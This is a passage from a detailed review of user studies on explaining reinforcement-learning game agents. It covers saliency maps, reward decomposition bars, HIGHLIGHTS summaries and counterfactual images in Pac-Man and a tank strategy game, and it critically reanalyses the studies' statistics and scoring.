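where a is the action the agent chose, s is the original screen, and s_o is the same screen without the object. If going left has a Q-value of 12 with a cherry on the screen and 10 without it, the cherry gets +2. If painting over a ghost raises the Q-value from 12 to 15, the ghost gets −3. The sign therefore separates objects that raise the agent's expected reward from objects that lower it, which the squared formula of Greydanus and colleagues cannot do.

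The object formula also uses only the Q-value of the chosen action, but it can still highlight things that had no effect on the choice. If removing the ghost raised the Q-value of every move by 3, the formula would highlight the ghost even though the agent would choose the same move without it. Puri and colleagues make this criticism too.

Iyer and colleagues recruited 40 people from the University of Pittsburgh. In the matching task, participants watched a five-second clip twice, then saw three frames of an object saliency map and judged whether the map came from that clip. In half of the 20 trials, the map came from another clip in which Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently, so participants couldn't answer from its location alone.

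Participants were right 61.0 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5 percent in the first half to 65.5 percent in the second. Pooling the answers worked better. When the researchers ranked the trials by the share of people who said "match", a true match ranked above a false one about 81 percent of the time. Some of the printed p-values don't fit the test statistics beside them, but the improvement is statistically significant either way. The result shows that people could connect the maps to the game with some difficulty, and the maps can't explain anything to people who can't make that connection.

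Participants who answered "match" also explained the move in writing. The researchers give the example that Pac-Man went up to eat more pellets while avoiding a ghost from below. They planned to measure how well such explanations agreed with the maps but give no figures. Agreement would not have shown that the explanations were right, because a map can mark a ghost as bad for the agent's prospects even if the agent did not move to avoid it.

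### Predicting the next move

For the prediction task, the researchers divided the participants into two equal groups. Everyone watched ten new clips that each stopped just before an important move. One group then saw three screenshots from the end of the clip, and the other saw object saliency maps of the same three frames. The map group predicted 58.0 percent of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5 percent, a difference that was not significant. Walls ruled out some directions in some trials, so the chance level varied and it is hard to say how good either score was.

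The map group saw saliency maps instead of screenshots, so the study did not test the effect of adding maps to ordinary viewing. The maps also did not clearly show the walls or what each object was. Iyer and colleagues also suspect that participants had too little training with the maps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation of Reinforcement Learning Model in Dynamic Multi-Agent System*, suggest that the score was also modest because a map often highlighted several objects at once, leaving people unsure which one would determine the move.

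Maps may even do harm. Puri and colleagues gave chess puzzles to 40 players, who solved 57 percent of them without a map, 41 percent with maps made by the Greydanus formula and 25 percent with maps made by the Iyer formula. The players solved 72 percent with the researchers' own maps, which are meant to highlight only pieces relevant to the chosen move. The researchers write that the Iyer maps were slightly better than no map, so either that sentence or the 25 percent figure must be wrong. Solving a puzzle differs from understanding an agent, but the results suggest that highlighting irrelevant pieces can distract even people who know the game well.

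In the Pac-Man experiment, the two groups had similar averages, but the difference between them varied widely from trial to trial. The screenshot group did better on one of the ten trials and the map group on two. With ten comparisons, a few such results could be due to chance, and none of the three would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for this. However, a test across all the trials found that the better format depended on the trial.

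The ninth trial gives the best evidence of whether people attributed goals to the agent. Pac-Man was heading down and could turn left towards a cherry or continue towards some dots. In the screenshot group, 75 percent predicted that it would turn left, and all but one of their explanations mentioned the cherry. In the map group, 60 percent correctly predicted that it would continue down, and they pointed to the dark shapes below. Iyer and colleagues warn that people are easily drawn to interpret such an agent in human terms, as seeking food and avoiding ghosts, when it has only learned to maximise its reward. Most of the screenshot group seem to have done this when they predicted that it would turn towards the cherry.

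The map group's better prediction doesn't necessarily mean that they understood the agent, because anyone who followed the darkest shapes would have given the same answer. Iyer and colleagues write that the agent went down for the dots, which attributes a goal to it. Their map only partly supports this. Painting over the dots one at a time shows how much the Q-value of going down falls, but not whether the agent would then have turned left for the cherry.

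## A strategy game explained with saliency maps and reward bars to 124 non-experts

The object saliency maps of Ms. Pac-Man marked both the cherry and the dots but could not show how the agent weighed one against the other. Reward bars, a chart that splits the agent's predicted future reward into named kinds such as damage to enemies, can show such a trade-off. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars and saliency maps, separately and together, on 124 people with no training in AI. Anderson and colleagues published a fuller analysis of the same experiment in 2020.

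### A game of fourteen decisions

Viewers of StarCraft had missed many important events, so the researchers built a strategy game in which viewers could miss very little. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. At each decision it must attack one object: a large or small fort, a tank, a town or a city. Enemy objects are black and friendly ones are white. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damage to itself or its friends. Its opening attack, for example, earned 21 points for damage and 100 for destroying the target. After destroying something, the tank moves to a new map with whatever health it has left. A large fort is worth more points than a small one but does more damage, so the agent has to balance immediate points against survival.

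The participants were students at Oregon State University. The researchers excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. About half studied engineering, and 97 had at least ten hours' experience with strategy games. Thirty-one people saw no explanation, 31 saw saliency maps, 32 saw reward bars and 30 saw both.

All participants went through the same 14 decisions. At each one, they clicked on the object they expected the tank to attack and wrote down why. They saw the agent's move and the explanation for it only after answering, so an explanation could help only with later decisions. At the end, they described the agent's method in a few sentences.

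The researchers made the saliency maps by changing one property of an object at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much the agent's estimates changed. They told participants that the maps were like where the AI's eyeballs fall, and that the reward bars were the AI's prediction of its future score.

### How reward bars split a Q-value

An ordinary Q-value is one number, which mixes everything the agent expects to gain and lose. With reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate estimate for each kind of reward, and the Q-value is their sum:

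Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here c stands for a kind of reward and the sum runs over all kinds. The tank agent had six. In the following example, with invented numbers, it can attack an enemy fort or an enemy tank that is threatening a friendly city:

| Kind of reward | Attack the fort | Attack the tank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to enemy forts | 40 | 25 | +15 |
| Destruction of enemy forts | 75 | 45 | +30 |
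| Damage to friendly forts | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Destruction of friendly forts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Damage to towns and cities | −15 | −5 | −10 |
| Destruction of towns and cities | −35 | −20 | −15 |
| Total Q-value | 60 | 40 | +20 |

The values for enemy forts are positive even if the agent attacks the tank, because it expects to attack forts later. The agent chooses the fort, which totals 60 points against 40 for the tank. The totals alone would show a viewer only that the agent prefers the fort by 20 points. The bars also show that the agent expects more harm to the city if it attacks the fort, and that the extra points from forts outweigh this harm.

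The agent chooses by adding up these numbers, so the bars show its decision-making more directly than a saliency map does. But each bar is a prediction and can be wrong.

### Better descriptions without better predictions

The researchers scored each final description on a scheme that gave 100 points for four basic ideas about the agent. People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw none (F = 8.37, p = 0.005). Judging from the published figures, the gap was large, at about 23 points, though individual scores typically varied by about 31 points around their group's average. Neither explanation alone significantly improved scores compared with no explanation.

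When the researchers pooled the groups, the 62 people who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored higher than the 62 who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.086). All these p-values may be a little too low, because the researchers assigned whole sessions of up to six people to a group but analysed the participants as if they were independent.

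The accuracy of people's predictions varied far more from one decision to the next than descriptions would suggest. At four decisions, at least 75 percent of the people without explanations were right, so explanations could add little. At decisions 10 and 12, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Everyone who had only reward bars was wrong at decision 10.

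At decisions 6, 9 and 11, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with none predicted best. The researchers think the extra information overwhelmed people. One participant with both explanations tried to combine the tank's health, the targets' health and whether each target was a friend or an enemy, and got decision 6 wrong. Another, with no explanation, correctly picked the enemy with the lowest health. The researchers' interpretation is plausible, but they singled out these three decisions after seeing the results, and with 14 decisions and four groups, some results like these would occur by chance.

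No group got better over time at predicting what the agent would do next, including people who had seen a dozen explanations. Everyone saw the decisions in the same order, so harder maps towards the end could have hidden some learning.

Rachum and colleagues class this experiment among tests that equate understanding with the ability to predict outputs. By that standard, the explanations had no clear benefit. In 2020 the Oregon researchers thought it was unclear whether reward bars had helped people predict. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues from the same group later wrote in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* that the bars had helped more than saliency maps, but they called the results highly inconsistent.

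The reasons people gave for their predictions suggest why the bars helped unevenly. People with reward bars often tried to guess what the next bars would look like, then chose the attack with the largest expected reward. They did this at about 3.4 of the 14 decisions on average, compared with 1.0 for similar guesses about saliency maps in the saliency group. People who had only reward bars also mentioned what was on the game map less often than any other group. Guessing the bars may have left them less time to look at details such as the tank's health.

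### The effort of reading the explanations

After the last decision, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire for rating how demanding a task was. Those who had seen reward bars reported more mental demand than those who had seen only saliency maps, by about half a standard deviation (p = 0.007).

The researchers left the group without explanations out of this comparison, so it doesn't show that reading reward bars is harder than watching with no help. The groups also saw different amounts of material. The reward-bar group saw 24 bars, one for each of six kinds of reward under four possible attacks, while the saliency group saw a single row of maps. People with both explanations saw the bars and four rows of maps. The amount of information might explain the whole difference.

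Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others. The group with both saliency maps and reward bars ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups combined. At every decision, this group took longer than expected from the other groups' times for the game, the bars and one row of maps. The additional rows of maps could account for some of the extra time, but the researchers did not track where people looked.

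Explanations can also reduce the load. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) found that people who received explanations of an agent reported a significantly lower load than those who received none. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that explanations reduced mental demand in a task outside games, in all three formats tested. The extra effort in the tank game may therefore come from the display rather than from explanation itself.

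*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, proposes a shorter display that shows only the reasons that settle a choice between two actions. The method adds up the preferred action's disadvantages, then finds the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the total. In the invented example, attacking the fort has disadvantages of 10 and 15. The advantage of 30 from destroying enemy forts is enough to outweigh their total of 25, so the viewer would see that bar and the largest disadvantage, the 15 for destroyed towns and cities, instead of all 24 bars. Anderson and colleagues had deliberately shown everything because they wanted the explanation to be complete.

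### The city that the agent did not save

At decision 4, an enemy tank threatened a friendly city. Most participants expected the agent to attack the tank, but it attacked another enemy. Some based their prediction on the tank's low health. Others thought the agent had to deal with the danger to its friends, and one wrote, "before attacking you need to save your territory first". The word "you" suggests this person was working out what a good player should do, which may not be what the agent would do.

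The researchers report that 77 percent of participants got this decision wrong, but also that only 19 people got it right, which would put the error rate at 85 percent. Either way, participants did no better than chance. About 13 of the 19 had seen reward bars. The groups with bars also did better at decision 7, where the agent again ignored an enemy tank, so the bars probably helped somewhat. Still, most people who saw them expected a rescue.

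The participants had some reason to be misled. They had seen the agent face an enemy tank once before, at decision 3, and it had attacked. The tank was the only enemy on that map, so an agent that attacked whichever enemy was worth most would have done the same.

The participants were right that the city mattered. The agent lost points when a friendly city was harmed, so protecting cities was part of its trained goal. But they misjudged how much the city mattered compared with the points from attacking forts. None of the six kinds of reward covers damage to enemy tanks, although the rules of the game award points for damaging any enemy. If the list of six is complete, shooting a tank could help the agent only by reducing harm to its friends, and the agent would lose no points for that harm if it died before the city fell.

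The researchers conclude that the agent would attack enemy tanks only if nothing else was left to attack. The three maps with tanks fit this conclusion, but they also fit an agent that would attack a tank to save a city if the danger were great enough. A counterfactual test could keep the same map and make the tank more dangerous or the city more valuable. If the agent never switched to the tank, the researchers' conclusion would be much better supported.

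### Penalties that the agent would never pay

The agent also had a flaw that was much harder to see. Its estimates for harm to friendly objects were strongly negative even when it was about to attack an enemy. Yet after training, it appeared never to attack a friend unless it had no other choice. Anderson and colleagues call this prediction error "paranoia" and traced it to the learning rule.

That rule is called SARSA. For each kind of reward, it updates the estimate like this:

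Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q_c(s, a) + α × (R_c(s, a) + γ × Q_c(s′, a′))

R_c is the reward of that kind that followed the move, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far each update shifts the old estimate. In this game α was 0.1 and the discount γ was 0.9. SARSA uses a′, the action the agent takes next, even if that action is random, whereas the rule of Mnih and colleagues uses the best action in the next situation.

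Suppose the agent attacks an enemy fort, and its estimate for the destruction of friendly forts is 0 for that move. On the next map it makes a random move and attacks a friendly fort, which has an estimate of −100. SARSA then changes the estimate for the earlier move, the harmless attack on an enemy, to

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × (−100)) = −9.

During training, nine moves in ten were random at the start and one in ten at the end. If three of the four objects on the next map are friendly, an agent that moves at random a tenth of the time will hit a friend 7.5 percent of the time. That next decision alone would bring the estimate for the earlier move to about −6.75, and each further decision the tank might survive to make would lower it more. The random moves stopped after training, but the estimates still included the penalties from them.

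SARSA was nevertheless a sensible choice for learning separate estimates. Russell and Zimdars showed in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the separate estimates lead to the best overall behaviour if each is learned with SARSA, but not if each is learned with ordinary Q-learning. In an example from Juozapaitis and colleagues, an agent using ordinary Q-learning stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall until the game ended. One set of estimates was based on the agent later collecting some gold, and another on it later taking the treasure, which would end the game. The agent could not do both in the way the sum of the estimates implied.

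Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend a rule that avoids both problems. It finds the next action with the highest total and updates every kind of reward as if the agent will take that action. In the example above, the best next action would be an attack on an enemy, so the estimate for friendly forts would stay at 0. They argue that making fewer random moves during training would not be enough, because the bars also cover actions the agent rarely chooses, and the agent has to try those actions to learn their value. But the size of the error depends on the game. In the small grid with the treasure, the estimates learned with SARSA were also almost exactly right.

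Only eight participants mentioned the tank agent's false penalties, and all eight had seen reward bars. If the bars had made no difference, there would be about a 0.3 percent chance that all eight came from the half of the participants who saw them. This is the experiment's clearest evidence that an explanation revealed something people could not learn from watching. Still, 54 of the 62 people who saw bars did not mention the penalties.

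Participants who noticed the penalties may have misunderstood where they came from. One thought the agent was afraid of a future map with four friendly forts, where it would have to attack a friend. That worry would be reasonable if the game could produce such a map. Participants could not have learned from the screen that there were random moves during training. In a repair test like the one Rachum and colleagues propose, noticing the penalties would help, but participants would need to know about the learning rule to make the repair.

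It is also unclear whether the false penalties changed what the agent did. They made a long life look worse than it was, so they would have favoured moves that used up the tank's health. The agent tended to go on what the researchers call "suicide" missions when its health was low. But an agent with correct estimates might do the same, because there is no reason to save the health of a tank that is about to die. The researchers could have separated these explanations by retraining the agent with the rule that Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend and checking whether the missions stopped, but they do not report doing so.

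Ten of the 15 people who mentioned that the agent behaved differently near death had seen saliency maps, which the researchers count as a strength of the maps. Chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the maps more than a tenth of the time.

### A score based on what the designers wanted

The description score is the main evidence that the explanations improved people's mental models, so it matters how the researchers awarded the points. Six of them, including two who had designed the agent, drew up the marking scheme. The most important entries were these:

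| Claim in the description | Points |
|---|---|
| The agent acts consistently | +25 |
| It maximises its score | +25 |
| It attacks enemies rather than friends | +25 |
| It prefers large forts to small ones | +12.5 |
| It prefers healthier enemies | +12.5 |
| It expects penalties for living too long | +10 |
| It prefers forts to tanks or does little to protect friends | +10 |
| It pursues some goal other than its score | −15 |
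| It tries to preserve itself | −15 |
| It protects its friends | −5 |
| It picks off weak enemies | −5 |

The first five entries come from four concepts that, in the researchers' words, the designers "wanted the agent to abide by". The researchers treated these intentions as the truth about the agent, but they do not report how often its moves followed each concept. They had the agent, so they could have counted, over thousands of games, how often it chose the healthier of two similar enemies.

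Some of the decisions suggest that the answer would not have been "always". The participant who correctly predicted decision 6 expected the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health, an answer that would have lost points if stated as a general rule. The participant who got the decision wrong had written that the agent attacks enemies with more health, which would have earned points. At decision 10, one of the few people who predicted correctly thought that the agent wanted to maintain its own health, and the researchers suggest that its health may have been key to that move. Yet "it tries to preserve itself" carried one of the two largest deductions. These are single decisions, and a general rule can have exceptions, but a viewer who accurately reported what happened in them could have lost marks.

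The 25 points for "it maximises its score" are a particular problem, because anyone might guess that an agent was trained to do this in a game with a score on the screen. Reward bars made that guess easier, since the researchers had introduced them as predictions of the score. Of the 46 people who mentioned score maximisation, 36 had seen the bars. That is 58 percent of the people with bars and 16 percent of those without, which accounts for about 10 points of the gap between their average scores. The whole gap was probably about 14 points, if the scores in all four groups were as spread out as in the two groups for which the researchers give figures. Most of the benefit of reward bars may therefore have come from people repeating what they had been told the bars predicted.

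Among people who saw no explanation, those with experience of strategy games tended to write higher-scoring descriptions (a correlation of 0.44), but they were hardly better at predicting the agent's moves (0.09). They seem to have known what a strategy-game agent ought to do, and they earned marks for that knowledge whether or not they had learned it from this agent. In the two groups with reward bars, gaming experience made little difference to the descriptions, perhaps because the bars gave everyone the same ideas.

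The highest-scoring description shows how hard it is to mark such answers. Its writer thought that the agent gave a positive value to its own destruction, because a weakened tank would have to attack allies to stay alive. In this account, the agent attacked the largest and healthiest base to take as much damage as possible, for the good of its allies. The description earned points for including the preference for large, healthy targets and the exaggerated penalties. The marking scheme could not settle whether the agent chose those targets in order to be damaged, and an agent seeking only more points would have chosen them too.

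Answers to a narrower question would be easier to score. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), for example, reports that reward bars helped people who watched Pac-Man clips judge which rewards an agent preferred.

### Looking for known flaws

Dodge and colleagues suspected that people had trouble forming a coherent model of the tank agent because the agent had no coherent model of the game. They built a StarCraft II agent that predicts how the game will develop and searches through possible moves. Eleven students examined its predictions, and another 11 used the same display without them. The first group made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 in the second group. The first group therefore used the explanations more, though some of the statements counted may have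 been wrong.

The researchers then changed what viewers did with the explanations by adapting the after-action review, a procedure that the US Army developed in the 1970s. Viewers first say what they think should happen in the next few rounds, then watch, and then write down what happened and why. In a later experiment, people who followed this procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems with the agent, while people who had the same explanations without the procedure reported 6.3. When the researchers compared the reports with ten flaws in the agent's reasoning, they found that people who followed the procedure had identified more of the ten and made a smaller share of false reports. Since both groups had the same explanations, the improvement must have come from the procedure, but the experiment does not show which of its steps made the difference.

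## Telling apart Pac-Man agents that value different things

In the tank game study, researchers marked people's descriptions against what the agent's designers had wanted it to do. Researchers can set a firmer standard by training several agents on one game, each with a different reward function, and checking whether viewers notice the difference. A Pac-Man agent rewarded only for power pills, for example, should value something different from one rewarded for staying alive. Four studies did this with Pac-Man between 2021 and 2023, and Towers and colleagues later did it with their four Ms. Pac-Man agents.

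### Where the right answers come from

In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot is worth 10 points, a power pill (which turns the ghosts blue and edible) is worth 50, and ghosts eaten in a row are worth 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) trained one agent on this score in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*. They gave viewers credit for writing that the agent ate blue ghosts, but none for writing that it ate dots.

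*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes an agent trained on almost the same rewards, divided by ten and with a penalty for dying. After following its moves and Q-values through several full games, the researchers concluded that it valued dots most, because the maze contains so many of them. The two agents may really have played differently, since the teams trained them differently. But nobody could have reached both conclusions from the reward functions alone.

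The answer keys are therefore partly the researchers' own interpretations of the agents' goals. They had watched each agent much more than any participant had, but mostly in ordinary play.

### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses what people see

Nobody can watch an agent in every situation, so three of the four studies used a policy summary, a short selection of clips or frames meant to show how the agent behaves overall. They made the selection with versions of HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018. The program lets the agent play many games and calculates the importance of each situation s:

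I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum are over the available actions. Suppose Pac-Man reaches a junction with a ghost just above it. Going left has a Q-value of 30, going right 28 and going up 5, so the junction has an importance of 25. In an empty corridor where the two directions have values of 12 and 11, the importance is 1. The program keeps the most important situations so far, with the moves just before and after each one. When a more important situation comes up, it replaces the least important one. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary, so that viewers don't see several clips of nearly the same situation.

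In Amir and Amir's experiments, 88 people judged which of two Ms. Pac-Man agents played better. They were right more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after watching randomly chosen ones.

Huber and colleagues had to change the formula because their agents could choose between nine joystick moves. Two of the three agents neglected some of the moves and so had learned little about their value, which made the lowest Q-value uninformative. The researchers subtracted the second-highest Q-value instead. This gives the junction an importance of only 2, because Pac-Man has two good ways out. The summary will therefore favour situations with a single good move. But the new formula can overlook some of these situations, because "left" and "up-left" do the same thing in many places. If an agent has learned the correct value of both, the gap between them is zero, even where going left is the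 only way to survive.

Both formulas find situations where the agent's choice matters a lot, but these may not be the ones that reveal its goal. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) describe an agent that lost points for eating the power pill. Some of its most important situations had Pac-Man right beside the pill, because eating it would have been a serious mistake. A viewer who saw such a frame could easily conclude that the agent was trying to eat the pill.

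### Adding saliency maps to the clips

Huber and colleagues trained three agents: one rewarded with the game score, one rewarded only for power pills, and one rewarded with the score but penalized 100 whenever a ghost ate it. They recruited 133 people online and showed them five clips of each agent, roughly three seconds long, with the score hidden. Half the people saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and half saw clips picked at random from 10,000 recorded steps. About half of each group also saw a saliency map as a green overlay.

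These maps come from tracing the Q-value of the chosen move back through the network, rather than from blurring the screen. The method divides that value among the neurons that contributed to it until it reaches the pixels. In the middle layers it follows only the strongest contributor, so the map highlights a small patch instead of half the maze. The researchers checked the method by replacing the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. The maps depended on what the network had learned, but not enough on its last layers, so they looked much the same whichever move the agent was about to make.

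Participants described each agent's strategy and picked up to three of six objects that they thought mattered most to it. They gained points for picking objects connected with the agent's goal and for picking Pac-Man itself, whose position all three agents relied on, and lost points for wrong objects. They then saw the agents in pairs and chose one from each pair to play on their behalf, with a bonus if they picked the one that scored more. Guessing would be correct half the time.

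| | Random clips | Random clips with maps | Selected clips | Selected clips with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object score, all three agents together | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Better agent chosen | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

Well-chosen clips raised the object score both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p < 0.001). People who saw these clips also named the agents' particular goals more often. They were better at picking the stronger agent too, although this difference was significant only without maps.

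The maps added little. They did not change the object score on selected clips, and on random clips people with maps scored lower than people without. The researchers tested only whether maps raised scores (p = 0.965). The same test for whether maps lowered scores would give a p-value of about 0.035, so maps on uninformative clips may have misled people. Maps seemed to help people with random clips pick the stronger agent, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.062).

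The strongest evidence for the maps comes from the written descriptions. Among people who saw selected clips, those with maps scored 2.13 and those without scored 1.50 (p = 0.088). Most of this difference came from people writing that the agent attended to the area around Pac-Man, which the marking scheme rewarded. The green patch showed them this, much as the maps in the Breakout study showed students the hint pixels. All three agents attended to that area, so noticing it couldn't help anyone tell them apart. The marking scheme didn't separate the agents very well either. Apart from "avoids ghosts", the same statements earned points for the score-trained agent and the ghost-fearing one, so a person could write one description for both and get most of the marks.

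Many participants ignored the maps. Fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers mentioned the maps' green highlighting. In pilot tests, some people thought an agent was good if its attention was spread over the maze, because it seemed to take more into account, but it had not yet learned what was important. The few participants with a background in AI appeared to pick the stronger agent more often with maps, but there were only four or five of them in each group.

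### Adding reward bars

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* predicted that reward bars would be easier to interpret than heat maps. Besides a dot-eating agent, the researchers trained one mainly to eat power pills and one mainly to eat blue ghosts. They analysed answers from 159 people in four groups, who saw either random or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV situations, with or without bars. Each question named two things, such as dots and power pills, and asked whether the agent cared more about the first, more about the second or equally about both, so chance level was one in three.

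The bars clearly improved people's answers, however the researchers had chosen the situations (p < 0.001). Huber, Demmler and colleagues later reported in *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) that the score with bars was 60 percent. Without bars, people did better with selected clips than with random ones (p = 0.002), but the selection made no significant difference overall when bars were shown.

The bars did well even though participants who had them saw only still frames, while the others saw short videos. But the researchers acknowledge that the questions suited the bars unusually well. They had worked out the right answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars displayed. A participant could have answered by comparing the bars' heights, without forming any idea of how the agent played.

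Most people still failed to identify that the blue-ghost agent valued blue ghosts more than dots. With selected situations, 31 percent of people with bars and 30 percent of people without them got this right. With random situations, 20 percent with bars and 12 percent without did. No group did better than guessing, and the group that saw random situations without bars did clearly worse. An agent heading for a ghost eats every dot in the corridor, which is probably what most people saw.

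The researchers explain that this agent's Q-values for ghosts and dots were close. That is odd, because under their weights the first ghost should have been worth 2,000 times as much as a dot. Perhaps the agent expected to catch very few ghosts. If so, the people who answered "dots" described its play fairly well, even if they were wrong about its reward.

The same team ran a similar test with 127 people and four simulated highway drivers. The bars helped there too, but HIGHLIGHTS did not, possibly because a driver's preferences can show in only a few ways on a highway.

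### How a network draws a counterfactual image

Huber and colleagues tested counterfactual images, the kind of altered frame that had helped people find Olson and colleagues' flawed Space Invaders agent. In one example, Pac-Man takes a detour to a pill while a ghost is nearby. When the ghost is removed from the frame, Pac-Man takes the shortest path. This suggests that the agent took the detour to avoid the ghost, not because it had missed the shorter route.

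To make such images, the researchers record hundreds of thousands of frames from an agent's games and sort them into five piles according to the move the agent chose: up, down, left, right or nothing. They then train two neural networks against each other. The generator takes a frame and a different move, and redraws the frame to look as if it came from that move's pile. The discriminator learns to distinguish redrawn frames from real ones and to identify which pile a frame belongs to. Training adjusts the generator to reduce

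loss = unrealism + wrong move + 10 × reconstruction error

Unrealism is high when the discriminator classifies the frame as redrawn. The "wrong move" part is high when the discriminator assigns the frame to a move other than the requested one. The reconstruction error is the difference between the original frame and the one the generator produces when it converts the altered frame back to the original move. This discourages needless changes, because the generator would have to undo them.

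The agent only supplies the labelled frames for this training, so an image can pass the discriminator without changing what the agent does. Huber and colleagues checked for this by feeding their images back to three Pac-Man agents. The agent that chased blue ghosts made the requested move 59 percent of the time, the one that sought power pills 49 percent and the one that feared ghosts 46 percent. With the older method of Olson and colleagues, the figures were 28, 20 and 20 percent. Participants in the user study saw 15 of the new images. If these were typical, the agent would not have made the move in the caption for about seven of them.

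An image that does change the agent's move amounts to a small counterfactual test of one decision. The generator can alter several things at once, so it may still be unclear which alteration changed the move. For the ghost-fearing agent, it altered more than half of the colour values in an average frame, though mostly by tiny amounts.

### Understanding the agents and choosing between them

The agent that chased blue ghosts was trained on the ordinary game score, and the one that avoided ghosts was trained with a reward of 1 for every step it survived. Huber and colleagues showed 81 people five frames of each agent's play, selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, along with the move the agent made in each frame. Thirty people saw only these frames, 28 could also fade each frame into an image made by Olson's method, and 23 could fade it into an image made by Huber and colleagues' new method. Participants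 then chose up to two objects they thought were most important to the agent's strategy. They earned a point if they chose the right object and no others, though they could also choose Pac-Man without affecting their score.

People without images averaged 0.80 out of three points, people with Olson's images 1.18, and people with the new images 1.65. Someone who picked one object other than Pac-Man at random would average 0.6, so people learned very little from the plain frames. People with the new images scored significantly higher than people without images (p = 0.001) and people with Olson's images (p = 0.038).

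Part of this difference may come from the exclusions. The researchers recruited 30 people per group and excluded, among others, anyone who never looked at a counterfactual image. That check could not exclude anyone from the group without images, which kept all 30 people, while the group with the new images lost seven. But if those seven had averaged 0.6, as guessers would, that group's mean would have been about 1.4, still well above 0.80.

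The same people then chose which agent should play for them, once to earn more points and once to survive longer. Neither kind of image helped them choose. The agents' results may explain why. The ghost-fearing agent survived for about 6,490 steps on average, compared with 708 for the ghost-chasing one, but scored 944 points to the other's 2,036. Huber and colleagues point out that people often assume a Pac-Man that lives longer will score more. A viewer who correctly saw that an agent feared ghosts could still wrongly pick it to earn points if they didn't know enough about the game.

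Huber and colleagues also compare their result with the two earlier studies. They report 37 percent of the maximum score with saliency maps, 50 percent with their own images (although 1.65 out of 3 is 55 percent) and 60 percent with reward bars. This ranking means little because the tests were so different. For example, the saliency-map study deducted points for wrong objects, and guessing would earn about 33 percent on the reward-bar questions but perhaps 20 percent in the image study. If guessing counted as 0 and a perfect score as 100, the images would score 44 and the bars 40.

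### Hunting or eating

Luss and colleagues used a small Pac-Man game with one ghost and one power pill. They trained one agent to eat all the food and another to hunt the ghost, then asked people which agent an explanation described.

Their method is meant to show where an agent is heading. It finds the paths the agent is most likely to take between situations, then groups the situations that these paths connect closely. Within each group it picks out "strategic states", which lie on many of the paths out of the group. In a maze of four rooms, the groups match the rooms almost exactly, and the strategic states are the doorways. The researchers describe strategic states as intermediate goals, but any agent leaving a room has to use a doorway, so passing through one is weak evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

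The researchers compared strategic states with an explanation based on a decision tree, which groups situations by the move the agent makes. After removing five probable duplicates, they had 32 responses from people with technical backgrounds. Each person answered ten questions about each type of explanation, choosing "Hunt", "Eat" or "Unclear". People were right significantly more often with strategic states (p = 0.01). Part of this gap in accuracy comes from people declining to guess, because they answered "Unclear" to fewer than 5 percent of the questions about strategic states but to more than 25 percent of those about the decision tree. If they had guessed instead and been right half the time, the gap in accuracy would have been about ten percentage points smaller.

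This was probably the easiest goal question in any of these studies, because the instructions described both goals and participants first worked through an example of each type of explanation with the reasoning spelled out. Nobody judged the agents from ordinary clips, so strategic states may help people tell the agents apart better than decision rules do, but no better than watching the game would.

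### Counterfactuals that the game can reach

A redrawn frame may show a situation that could never arise in play. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) avoids this by playing the game forward from the present situation until it finds one where the agent would make the requested move. It gives priority to situations that are only a few moves away, that the agent's usual play would lead to, and where the result does not depend on luck.

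RACCER was compared with GANterfactual-RL on a 5-by-5 grid, where the agent has to line up with a dragon and shoot it, and must chop down or walk round any trees and walls in between. All of RACCER's counterfactuals produced the requested move, compared with 58 percent of GANterfactual-RL's. RACCER found no counterfactual in about a quarter of cases, mostly ones where the agent would never make the requested move. The comparison was somewhat unfair to GANterfactual-RL, which was built for images.

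Gajcin and Dusparic taught 121 people about two agents. One took long routes to keep its penalties low, and the other chopped through walls to finish quickly. People who had seen RACCER's counterfactuals predicted 76 percent of the agents' moves correctly, and people who had seen GANterfactual-RL's predicted 71 percent (p = 0.019). Participants also said which agent they would choose to keep penalties low and which to finish fast. The RACCER group was right 53 percent of the time and the other group 59 percent, which was not a significant difference. Guessing would have given 50 percent. The two agents differed most clearly when they met a wall, so people could predict most moves without learning what set the agents apart. Every participant saw one of the two kinds of counterfactual, so it is unclear whether either was better than none.

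### Satisfaction and accuracy

All five studies also asked people to rate the explanations, and the ratings matched accuracy only some of the time:

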